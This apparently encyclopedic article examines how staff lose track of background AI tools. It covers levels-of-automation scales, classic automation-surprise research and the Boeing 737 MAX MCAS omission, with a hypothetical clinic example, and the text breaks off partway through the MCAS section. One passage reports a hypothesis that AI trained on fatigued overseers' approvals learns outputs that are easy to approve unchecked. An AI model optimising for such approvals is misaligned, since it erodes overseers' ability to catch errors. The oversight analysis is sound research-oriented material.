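# Human oversight of background AI tools: communicating the level of automation to staff and other stakeholders

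## Background AI tools and levels of automation

A background AI tool is an AI system that is triggered by an event or a schedule, rather than by a person's request, and does most of its work without displaying anything on a screen. Typical jobs are sorting incoming mail, filing documents, flagging records for attention, sending routine replies and updating databases. The people responsible for that work may never have opened the tool, and some may not know that their organisation has one.

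This makes human oversight harder. Human oversight is people's ability to monitor a system, step in, and reverse or stop what it does. It depends on their knowing the level of automation, which is how much of a task the system does alone and what it leaves for people to decide, approve or check. (Writers on AI often call this the "level of autonomy".) A nurse who believes that a colleague reads every message before the software files it has no reason to look for misfiled ones.

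The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a human used to do. The change from human to system matters in an office because colleagues could see a person doing the filing and ask about it.

### What sets the tool going

*Automation*, a textbook chapter by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), distinguishes software agents that respond only to a person's input from those that monitor continuously and act unprompted. Anyone who types a request knows that the tool exists and roughly when it started, and is usually waiting for the result. With a background tool, people have to learn some other way that it exists, when it started, and that there is a result to look for.

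A background AI tool acts when triggered by an event, time or condition, rather than when a user makes a request. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, part of the documentation for its agent-building product Copilot Studio, describes how this works. The agent's author chooses an event, such as a new file in a shared folder, a completed task, or a set interval of time. When the event occurs, the trigger sends the agent a message containing details of the event and any instructions the author has added for dealing with it. The agent then selects from the actions its author has defined and carries them out. A ten-minute timer starts this sequence 144 times a day without anyone typing a request.

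Microsoft's product also gives a simple example of a mode, a state of the system that determines how it responds to a given event. An agent does not react automatically to a new trigger until its author publishes the agent with that trigger. After publication, it reacts every time. A tool can have several modes with different levels of automation. If a colleague thinks the agent is still in testing when it has gone live, researchers call this mode confusion.

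*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents. It found that people configure the triggers, actions and limits of the business products by hand during design, but that many of these agents, once deployed, start on an event such as a new email or a database change and run without human involvement. Usually the person who configured the tool knows fairly exactly what it does, and everyone else knows only what that person has told them.

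Writers use the word "background" differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes "copilot" assistants that stay in the background until a user summons them. Because they wait for a request, they are not background tools in the sense used here. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025), a survey of agents that listen in on human conversations, uses the word only for steps in which the agent updates its own information and suggests nothing to anyone. The survey also distinguishes tasks that only read from tasks that also write, which is more useful for oversight. For example, looking up a calendar only reads it, but adding a meeting changes what everybody sees there next. A tool's action rights are the things it may do without a person's approval, and rights to write deserve the closest attention.

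### A clinic's message tool

A hypothetical clinic has an AI tool attached to its message inbox. The clinic receives 200 messages a day, and each one triggers the tool when it arrives. The tool files 120 of them without notifying anyone, drafts replies to 50 for staff to approve, and leaves the other 30 untouched. Staff therefore deal with 80 messages a day.

A receptionist who joined last month may not know that the tool exists, and may assume that the 80 messages are the whole day's post. A nurse who keeps seeing the tool's drafts may know that it exists, but not that it may also file a message no person has read. The drafts are slightly misleading because they suggest that everything waits for approval. The practice manager may know that the tool exists and that it may file unread messages, but still not know whether it is working this morning.

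That last doubt is reasonable, because this kind of software can stop working or slow down without anyone switching it off. In Microsoft's product, an agent cannot continue its session if it can't get information it needs or if one of its actions fails. Triggers that fire too often can also push the agent over its quota, and the service may then slow down. At the clinic, a short inbox could mean that little came in on Tuesday or that the tool has begun to file too much.

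Different information settles each of these doubts. The receptionist can learn that the tool exists from an announcement or a register of tools. The nurse needs a statement of what the tool is allowed to do. Neither source helps the manager, who needs a current signal from the system itself.

### Ten levels, and what the person hears

The best-known scale for describing how much a machine does alone comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, with their manipulators and sensors, and proposed a series of levels between fully manual and fully automatic. They wanted to counter the popular notion that a system either was automated or was not, according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a book in O'Reilly's online library, which adds that they never meant the scale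 as guidance for designers. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated it. In paraphrase, their ten levels run as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
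5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Up to level 4, a person must carry out every action. If nobody responds to a suggestion, a tool at level 5 does nothing, while a tool at level 6 carries out the suggestion.

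From level 7 upwards, the computer always chooses and acts, and the levels differ mainly in what the person is told. The computer reports every action at level 7, reports only when asked at level 8, reports what it selects at level 9, and reports nothing at level 10. Level 10 also removes the person's influence, since the computer ignores the person. If the clinic added an automatic report of every message filed, the tool would file the same 120 messages as before, but the filing would move from level 8 to level 7. At this end of the scale, telling people what the tool has done is therefore part of the level of automation, as well as a way of describing it.

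A background tool operates at level 8 only for people who know there is something to ask about. A searchable log of filed messages is no use to the new receptionist, who has never heard of the tool. In practice, the tool is at level 10 for that receptionist and at level 8 for the nurse at the next desk.

This problem is smaller at the lower levels. An article on air traffic control, hosted by the aviation safety library SKYbrary, places the decision aids then appearing at controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5. At those levels, the computer's output takes effect only through the controller, who therefore encounters the automation whenever it contributes something. Background tools do much of their work at higher levels.

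The scale has many critics, including Shneiderman (2020), whose *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* quotes Sheridan's own remark that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. The scale is still a convenient way to describe who takes an action and who is told about it.

### Four stages of a task

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The stages follow a simple model of a human operator, who senses information, perceives it and holds it in working memory, chooses a response, and carries it out. In examples from Hornbæk and colleagues, a system that moves a radar sensor to lock on to a target automates some of the information gathering, one that extrapolates a trend in a plant's output automates analysis,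 and one that plans a route around bad weather automates a decision.

The boundary between analysis and decision is easy to miss in office software. Hornbæk and colleagues place it at the point where the system has to make assumptions about costs and values. At the clinic, the tool performs analysis when it estimates that a message is probably just a thank-you note, and makes a decision when it files the message unread. That decision assumes that occasional mistakes are acceptable. Whoever configured the tool accepted that assumption, perhaps without noticing.

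A single decision can be automated at several levels. Hornbæk and colleagues assign about level 4 to a cockpit system that recommends a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground, because the pilot can ignore the recommendation. A system that takes control when the pilot fails to act could be anywhere from level 5 to level 8, depending on how much time it gives the pilot and what it tells them.

### Five roles for the user

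Feng and colleagues define an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement. They name each of their five levels after the role that remains for the user.

- Operator (level 1): the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand.
- Collaborator (level 2): the user and the agent both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
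- Consultant (level 3): the agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can request changes but may have no means of taking direct control.
- Approver (level 4): the agent contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, needs something like a password, or needs a sign-off on a consequential action.
- Observer (level 5): the user can read activity logs and can press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

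Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is or how many other systems it can reach. For example, an agent that can use only a calculator can do very little, but its autonomy may be high if it runs continuously in the background unsupervised. People could therefore be wrong to assume that a simple tool is closely supervised.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles to sort a company's internally built agents by risk, and Staufer and colleagues used them to classify commercial products, many of which span several levels. But a level's name or number means little unless readers know which scale it comes from. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, reproduces several competing scales. In one, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and contributes only when a human invokes it. In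 Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent takes the initiative. A staff notice saying that a tool "works at consultant level" could therefore mean either that the tool waits to be invoked or that it takes the initiative.

The roles also fit background tools awkwardly. Feng and colleagues define the user as the person or AI system that issues the initial request. At the clinic nobody issues one, because the patient is writing to the clinic, probably unaware of the tool, and the staff haven't asked it for anything that day. "Approver" and "observer" are still useful terms, but the clinic has to decide who fills those roles.

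### Why one number will not do

The clinic's tool comes out differently on every row:

| What the tool does | Messages a day | Ten-level scale | Stages the tool handles | Role for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files without notice | 120 | 8 if staff can look up what it filed, 10 if they cannot | All four | Observer, provided that someone has a log to read |
| Drafts a reply | 50 | 5 | Gathering and analysing; it proposes a decision and acts only on approval | Approver |
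| Leaves untouched | 30 | 1, as far as the reply is concerned | Gathering and some analysis | None of the five; staff do the work themselves |

The levels are only ranks, so averaging them to get a single figure is not sound arithmetic, and the result is misleading. With filing at level 8, the average weighted by the number of messages is (120 × 8 + 50 × 5 + 30 × 1) ÷ 200 = 6.2. At level 6, people get a limited time to veto, but none of the 200 messages is handled that way. With filing at level 10, the average is 7.4, close to the level at which the computer always reports what it did, which does not happen either. Quoting the highest level would hide the approval step for drafts. Quoting level 5, the part staff see most, would confirm the nurse's mistaken belief that a person approves everything.

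The rows do not show the sorting step. Before the tool files, drafts or leaves a message, it assigns the message to one of the three groups, and it does this for all 200 without approval. The tool therefore also selected the 30 untouched messages, although they look like ordinary manual work. If it wrongly puts an urgent message among the 120, the approval step for drafts offers no protection, because that message never becomes a draft.

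### Who needs to know what

Stakeholders are all the people who need to know the tool's level of automation to do their part. Each has a mental model of the tool, a working picture of what it does, when and why. These models can differ in detail, but for shared understanding they have to agree with one another and with what the tool actually does.

The nurses and receptionists who use the tool daily need to know which kinds of message never reach them, that drafts are not sent until someone approves them, how to find and undo a wrong filing, and how to tell when the tool has stopped. Their supervisors need to know who checks a sample of the 120 filed messages, how often, and who takes over when that person is away. Otherwise, each supervisor may assume that another is doing the checks.

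IT staff need to know what triggers a tool, what modes it has, how to stop it and which account it acts under. The account is easy to overlook, but event triggers in Microsoft's product can use only the agent author's credentials, so people who use a published agent might reach data through the author's access. Administrators can monitor the resources that agents consume and block event triggers altogether, but to judge the effect of blocking a trigger, they need to know which tools depend on it.

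Managers decide which action rights the tool should have. They need to be told explicitly that they have allowed software to file patients' messages that no one has read. They also need to know what harm a mistake could do and when anyone proposes to change the arrangement. Auditors review the tool's actions later, so they need records of what triggered the tool, what it did, which mode it was in, and which actions a person approved. Microsoft's product provides part of this through an activity page that records triggers and reactions step by step.

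Patients need the least technical detail. They should know whether a person will read their messages and how to reach someone quickly if the matter is urgent. A patient with chest pain would probably phone instead if they knew that software might file their message without anyone reading it.

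## Theory: why people lose track of automation that works unseen

Most of the theory about people losing track of automation dates from the 1980s and 1990s and comes from industrial control rooms and airliner cockpits. Operators there had far more to look at than a clinic's receptionist has, including dials, alarms and, in the cockpit, a control wheel that turned when the autopilot steered. The arguments need some adapting for a tool with no screen, and even then a few of them apply only in part.

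To make the translation easier, suppose the clinic's message tool has one extra rule. Whenever more than 100 messages in the inbox are unread, it sends new drafts straight to patients without the usual approval. The supplier set this rule so that nobody waits days for a reply in a busy spell. Messages that the tool has filed or answered by itself don't count as unread. Once the count falls back to 100, new drafts wait for approval again. Staff learned in training that drafts wait for approval, but no one told them about the exception.

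### The job that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at what remains for people to do once engineers have automated all they can. Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to remove them, but still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

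Taking over from automation requires skills, which fade without use, and an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to build up that picture, but someone who rushes in after an alarm has to act without it. Monitoring the automation is no easier. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research as showing that when very little happens, even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can signal a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. A compulsory log doesn't help much either, since a person can copy figures into it without taking them in.

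Nobody at the clinic watches the tool, so the half-hour limit matters only if the manager reacts by asking someone to read the 120 filed messages every day. Bainbridge's argument gives good reason to expect that person to read carelessly after a few weeks without finding a mistake. The loss of skill is probably the bigger worry. A nurse who used to read all 200 messages can recognise a worrying symptom mentioned in a thank-you note, but the receptionist who joined last month has never seen the 120 that are filed. Bainbridge reported a similar concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that the next generation would have no chance to acquire those skills.

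Bainbridge also points out that an automatic system can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it, so that nobody sees a trend until the system can no longer cope. The clinic's new rule can hide a staff shortage in this way. About 80 messages a day need a person. Suppose illness leaves enough staff to deal with only 60. Without the rule, the backlog would grow by 20 a day, and everyone would soon notice. With the rule, the tool starts answering patients itself when the backlog passes 100, then goes back to holding drafts for approval when the backlog drops. The backlog hovers around 100, and the tool makes up the shortfall by sending about 20 unapproved replies a day. The manager sees an inbox that is full but steady. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to monitor for unusual movements as well as correct them.

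*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument with uneven support. The vigilance limit comes from experiments, and some points about workload come from simulator studies. Others rest on anecdote, such as the plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was present. Bainbridge was writing about people whose job was to monitor one process, but one passage applies almost directly to the clinic. Drawing on a 1977 study by Enstrom and Rouse, Bainbridge says that the person must know which tasks the computer is handling, and how. Otherwise, the same problems arise as in a human team that has not agreed who does what.

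### Silence as the fault

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, accepted much of this diagnosis but argued that the fault lay in automation that gave people too little feedback. He rejected the common conclusion that there was too much automation.

The argument draws on three aviation cases. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the plane then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In the second case, fuel was leaking from one wing, and the autopilot kept turning the control wheel further to keep the aircraft level. Neither pilot noticed the wheel until the flight engineer remarked on an odd fuel reading. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

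The remaining case matters most to the argument because it involved no automation. In 1979 the captain of a commuter aircraft became incapacitated, and may have died, while flying the approach to an airport on Cape Cod. The first officer made nearly all the required callouts and got no answer, which seemed normal because this captain hardly ever answered. The plane crashed. United Airlines had earlier asked captains to feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Automation as such can't be the whole explanation, because a silent human can cause the same accident as a silent autopilot.

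Norman then imagines a captain handing control to a first officer instead of an autopilot. As the engine failed, the first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, and wonder aloud why. An autopilot makes the same corrections without reporting them. Norman attributes this partly to insensitive design and partly to automation working without feedback to people, which lets a designer finish the job without noticing that feedback is missing. The clinic's tool likewise sends replies equally well whether or not anyone at the clinic knows it is doing so.

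Three hand-picked cases cannot show how often silence causes accidents, and a thought experiment shows only what seems likely to the person who devised it. Norman did take part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a full-motion simulator, where the flight engineer again missed the position of the wheel despite having read the accident report. That result is a reason for caution about relying on a searchable log, because the crew had the information in front of them in a form that was easy to overlook.

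A tool with no screen is harder to notice than an autopilot, which at least moves a real wheel in front of two people, because nothing in the clinic moves when the tool starts sending. The Cape Cod case is also relevant to the manager's doubt about whether the tool is working this morning. If a tool gives no sign when it is working normally, staff can't tell when it has broken down. A regular signal of normal operation would fix that, but Norman was firm that adding more alarms would not. People need something closer to the way a good crew talks as it works, which is informative without being a nuisance, and in 1989 Norman thought nobody knew how to build it. The clinic's tool writes replies to patients, so it could presumably also report that it has sent 14 replies since nine o'clock and usually sends none. It is still hard to decide when such a message deserves a busy nurse's attention.

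Norman and Bainbridge agree about most of the facts but differ over whether information can replace involvement. If Norman is right, a well-judged daily summary would keep the clinic's staff aware of what the tool is doing. Bainbridge's remarks about logs and rare events suggest that staff would stop reading the summary after a month in which nothing went wrong, so even good feedback would do little to help them. Norman moved partly towards this view in a later essay on automated cars, which recalled the earlier argument as a claim that automation is most dangerous when it is mostly complete, because the people supervising it become complacent.

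### Automation surprises

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe an automation surprise as a flight crew being surprised by what the automatic flight system does or fails to do. The surprise comes late, after a mismatch has developed between what the crew thinks the system is set up to do and what it is actually set up to do. A pilot may have caused the mismatch by making an entry that suited a different mode, or the system may have changed mode by itself because of its internal logic or something it sensed outside.

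Mode changes that a tool makes by itself matter a good deal for background tools, because harm can result when people simply fail to step in. With a word processor, by contrast, mode confusion does no harm until the user types something.

Woods and Sarter found that crews generally did not discover the gap from their displays. They discovered it when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and sometimes that left too little time to recover. The risk was greatest when three conditions came together:

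- the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction from a person;
- people's mental models of how it works in different situations have gaps;
- the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

A background tool meets the first condition by definition, and it meets the third unless somebody works to prevent it. The clinic created the second by leaving the exception out of the training. Clinic staff are also worse placed than pilots, who are inside the aircraft they supervise and can see where it is going. Nobody at the clinic sees the patient's screen. The staff's first clue may be a phone call about a reply that no one remembers writing, and by then the patient may have acted on it.

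Another problem with the 100-message rule follows from what Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle. As trouble or pace increases, people have more to monitor and more to tell one another, so any extra work that a machine creates tends to come when they are least able to take it on. The clinic's tool gains its widest rights to act when staff have fallen behind and are unlikely to check the sent mail folder.

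This evidence is broader than Norman's and includes simulator studies, incident reports, surveys and many conversations with pilots and training managers. Woods and Sarter compare the pattern to a funnel, in which full simulations reveal many coordination failures, ordinary flights show them occasionally and mostly without consequence, and a few contribute to accidents. They credit the skill of pilots and airlines for much of the narrowing. Staff at a clinic could likewise misunderstand their tool for months and take the lack of complaints as proof that all is well. Pilots get lengthy training on their automation and a receptionist might get ten minutes, so it is uncertain how far the comparison holds.

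### Testing a manual and a display on paper

These arguments explain why people lose track, but they don't give the clinic a way to check whether its own manual and screen are good enough. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a formal test for that in 2002 and applied it to a modern autopilot. *Toward Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (Degani and Heymann, 2007) restates its criteria compactly. The test is roughly as follows.

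1. Describe the machine as a set of states and the transitions between them. A user can trigger a transition, and so can an internal process such as a timer or an event outside the machine.
2. Group the states into classes that the user has to tell apart. At the clinic there are two, "new drafts wait" and "new drafts go out".
3. Describe what the manual and display tell the user in the same form, as states and transitions. Degani and Heymann call this the user model.
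4. Start the two descriptions in matching states, feed both the same events, and note every combination that they can reach.
5. Look among those combinations for three kinds of fault.

In an *error state*, the user model indicates one mode while the machine is in another. In a *restricting state*, which some writers call a blocking state, the user can trigger a mode change that does not appear in the user model. In an *augmenting state*, the user has learned that a certain mode change is available, but the machine will not carry it out.

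For the clinic, the machine's state is the number of unread messages. The user model is very small. It has a single state, "new drafts wait", and no event ever leads out of it. Running the two together from 99 unread messages gives this:

| Event | Unread | What the tool does with a new draft | What staff expect | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99 | Holds it | Holds it | Yes |
| A message arrives and nobody opens it | 100 | Holds it | Holds it | Yes |
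| Another arrives and nobody opens it | 101 | Sends it | Holds it | No |
| Another arrives and the tool answers it | 101 | Sends it | Holds it | No |
| A nurse opens a message | 100 | Holds it | Holds it | Yes |

The error state appears at 101, though nobody at the clinic did anything to cause it. By the last row it is gone, but one patient has received a reply that no one approved. A supervisor who checked the tool before and after the error would find it behaving just as the training described.

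The same run contains restricting states. When 101 messages are unread, a nurse who opens one switches the tool back to holding drafts, without knowing that opening a message can do this. The reverse change is worse. Many people mark a message as unread to remind themselves to return to it, and doing so when the count is 100 starts the unapproved sending. An augmenting state would arise if the manual described a "Hold" button that makes all drafts wait, but the tool ignored the button while more than 100 messages were unread. Someone who had spotted the problem would then press the button and wrongly believe that the drafts were on hold.

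The manual could state that above 100 unread messages, the tool sends new drafts without approval. The user model would then be accurate and include both modes. But if the inbox listed only the latest 25 messages and showed no total, staff who knew the rule would still have to guess which mode the tool is in. Suppose a nurse marks a message as unread. If there were 60 unread messages, the mode stays the same, but if there were 100, the tool starts sending drafts without approval. Degani and Heymann do not allow the same user action in the same mode to lead sometimes to one mode and sometimes to another. They allow automatic events to have unpredictable results as long as the machine stays within one class, but a message arriving at the clinic can move the tool from one class to the other.

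A notice on the inbox reading "New drafts are going out without approval" would remove the error state if it tracked the tool's real mode, but the nurse would also need to see the unread count to foresee what marking one more message as unread will do. This follows from Degani and Heymann's rule for what a display can leave out. Two internal states can share one display only if they belong to the same class, offer the user the same actions, and stay in matching classes after any sequence of events that can start from both. Counts of 40 and 41 unread messages fail the last condition, because 60 more would bring them to 100 and 101, which are in different classes.

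Changing the tool may be easier. If a supervisor had to switch unapproved sending on and off by hand, the count would no longer matter, and a display with two readings would show staff everything they need to follow. In an abstract example, Degani and Heymann reduce a machine with 18 states and 42 transitions to a user model with 6 modes and 12 transitions.

The clinic's fault is easy to find by hand because there is only one odd rule. Four rules that can each be on or off already produce 16 combinations. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu justify formal methods by this sort of difficulty, saying that unexpected interactions between the parts of a system, including people, make failures hard to foresee.

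The test has limits, especially for AI tools. Degani and Heymann assume a fully specified machine that always responds in the same way to the same event, but an AI system that sorts messages may file one thank-you note and draft a reply to another that looks much like it. The test therefore suits the fixed rules around the AI, such as thresholds, timers and permissions, and is of little use for the sorting itself. It also examines documents and displays, so a pass shows only that someone who had read and remembered everything could follow the tool. The test doesn't determine which changes within a class deserve a notice, and Degani and Heymann leave that to the design team's judgement. For example, automatic gearboxes change gear without notifying the driver, while pilots have asked for a signal when some autopilot modes change internally.

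### The case against levels

The 100-message rule also means that the tool has no single level of automation. Drafting replies is normally at level 5 on the ten-level scale, but it rises to at least level 8 when there are more than 100 unread messages and returns to level 5 when the count drops below 100.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), think that such scales do more harm than good. They say the word "autonomy" mixes two properties: *self-sufficiency*, a machine's ability to manage by itself, and *self-directedness*, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more ability than freedom, because engineers did not trust them enough to let them use that ability. Bradshaw and colleagues call the opposite case, where a machine has more freedom than ability, over-trust. The clinic's rule is an example, since it gives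 the tool more freedom with 101 messages waiting than with 99, although the tool is no better at writing to patients.

They list seven objections to levels. Some concern designers, who get little practical guidance from a scale. Three bear directly on what to tell staff. Levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning, acting and cooperating with colleagues, as interchangeable. They can't always be ranked, because a machine can be low on one property and high on another. They also encourage people to picture a job as a sequence of steps when several functions are running at once, each with its own division of labour. A task force of the US Defense Science Board had recently reached a similar view and recommended that the Department of Defense abandon the debate over definitions of levels.

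Levels may still be useful for describing a tool. Bradshaw and colleagues mainly criticize the use of levels to plan what to build, and the task force granted that levels had served "to capture what was occurring in a system". A manager or an auditor mostly wants such a description. Suppose the clinic adopts a policy that no tool may operate above level 5 when writing to patients. Staff can compare products against the policy before buying, and an auditor can check compliance afterwards. The supplier's exception would clearly break the policy, and somebody might catch the problem before any patient received an unapproved reply.

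That works only if the clinic applies the scale to each function in each mode and asks about the highest level each function can reach. Even a careful rating is little help to the nurse, who needs to know what is happening to drafts now. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that formal schemes for the user's role leave out how much mental work each role involves. To approve properly, a person has to judge each decision as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's goals, plan and earlier actions, although the title "approver" suggests a light duty.

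### AI agents and the people who oversee them

That complaint is part of a larger argument. In a position paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that Bainbridge's ironies now apply to AI agents in a sharper form. Bainbridge said that automation leaves people badly prepared to step in, while Mitchell and colleagues say that overseeing an agent wears away the abilities needed to oversee it.

Mitchell and colleagues begin with the load on users, who have to pursue their own goals while approving the agent's actions, checking its results and anticipating harm. The agent produces material faster than anyone can read it, and people tire of approving its actions. They also argue that relying on AI weakens users' skills and critical thinking over time. For this claim they cite research, including studies that report loss of skill and reduced vigilance. They also cite measurements of lower brain connectivity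 in people who wrote essays with a language model, which they describe as initial evidence.

Data also support the claim that people check badly. Users in several studies took fluent writing, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence that oversight is tedious, and that people drift away from it, relies more on developers' own accounts of their work.

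The last step is the most worrying but has the least evidence behind it. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems on signals of human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour outputs that are easy to approve without careful checking, which would further weaken the next overseer's judgement. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and report no measurement of it in a working system.

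Even the better-supported steps don't quite establish the main claim. Much of the research concerns people who *use* AI for writing, coding or decisions, and the idea that *overseeing* an agent does the same damage is an inference. Most of these people also saw the AI's output, so their nearest match at the clinic is the nurse who approves 50 drafts a day. For the 120 messages that the tool files by itself, there may be no overseer to wear down. Bainbridge's older point about skills that new staff never acquire fits that case better.

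Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they argue, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The distinction between search engines and agents is sound, but the self-reports and the essay-writing study that they cite don't show whether people adapt over several years.

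Their remedies include regular practice at the task without AI, rotation between duties, and having outputs approved by someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. They also make two original proposals, which are to track whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise and to check whether an agent's style becomes easier to skim as its reviewers tire. They also recommend planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge warned against something similar in 1983, arguing that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate. A clinic that slipped two wrong drafts a week into the approval queue would find out whether its nurses read drafts before approving them. The clinic would be wise to tell the nurses about the practice and to make sure the tool could not send a planted draft automatically when the unread count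 passed 100.

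## Accident and incident reports: people who did not know what the automation would do

Woods and Sarter's funnel implies that most misunderstandings of automation do no harm and leave no record. For the few that end in a crash, investigators read flight recorders and company emails, interview the people involved, and can often trace the damage back to something a person did not know, and from there to a design decision. They have no comparable record of the times when the same ignorance made no difference, so a clinic can't use their reports to estimate how likely such a failure is.

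### A function missing from the manual

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. In their final report on the Lion Air crash, quoted by The Phnom Penh Post, Indonesia's investigators found that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS".

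Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's engines were larger than the previous model's and sat higher and further forward. According to FAA (2020), the US regulator's summary of its review of the aircraft, the new engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in a few unusual situations, such as the approach to a stall. MCAS corrects this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tends to drop and the pilot has to pull harder.

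MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim system, activated automatically when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. One activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which took about nine seconds. Pilots could override it with the trim switches on the control wheel, or disable it with two cutout switches between the seats.

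Two features of the original MCAS design made it dangerous. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. It also reset whenever a pilot used the trim switches and let go, so each correction allowed it to activate again. If the faulty reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Degani and Heymann would call this a restricting state, because pilots could trigger a change that their manual did not mention. The clinic would have a milder version of this problem if a nurse moved a wrongly filed message back to the inbox and the tool treated it as new and filed it again.

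### How Boeing came to leave it out

The emails and memos behind this omission appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. They judge Boeing harshly, but they quote the company's own records at length.

A Boeing design memo of November 2012 included a warning light for MCAS. The light would have come on if MCAS failed to activate, so it would not have alerted either crew when MCAS activated wrongly, but every pilot would have learned from it that MCAS existed. Boeing dropped the light, and a chief engineer later testified that the company had merged it into an existing light for the speed trim system. Speed trim is an older function that also moves the stabilizer automatically during manual flight, and MCAS is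 technically part of it.

In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. They complained in the company's tracking database that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", since manuals and training would have to change. They decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. One of them warned in an email summarising the meeting that emphasising a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact".

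Boeing had a strong reason to avoid that impact. The FAA has five levels of extra training for pilots who move to a new version of an aircraft, from reading a bulletin at level A to practice in a full simulator or aircraft at level E. Boeing wanted the 737 MAX to need no more than level B, which can consist of a computer lesson and a short test. In March 2016, hours after senior managers approved a redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the crew's operations manual. Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS operated only far outside normal flying, and the FAA approved the request.

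Boeing disputes that it hid anything. Its lawyers told the committee that employees had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and customers and described it as new, and the committee accepts that some of the information given to the FAA did this. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, also argued that pilots needed training in how to fly the aircraft more than an education in its systems. That is reasonable, because a manual that explained everything would be unusable. But Boeing had evidence that pilots might need to respond quickly to MCAS. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this finding. The committee said it was difficult to know whether Boeing's conduct was deceptive or merely poor judgement.

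Technical staff at the regulator, the FAA, also lacked some of the details they needed about MCAS, although the FAA as an organisation knew of the system. An international panel that reviewed the certification concluded that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in fragments, which made its implications hard to recognise. A clinic could make the same mistake if it told IT staff what the tool is permitted to do and the manager how often it makes errors, but told nobody both.

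Background AI tools gain functions through updates, and a supplier is similarly tempted to present each new function as a small improvement to something familiar. If the clinic's supplier had announced the 100-message rule as "faster drafting", the description would have been partly true, but the nurse would have learned nothing from it about unapproved replies.

### What the crews faced

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted the aircraft with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that was out of calibration. On the next flight the sensor triggered MCAS, and the two pilots struggled to keep the nose up until a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told them what to do. They used the cutout switches and landed safely in Jakarta.

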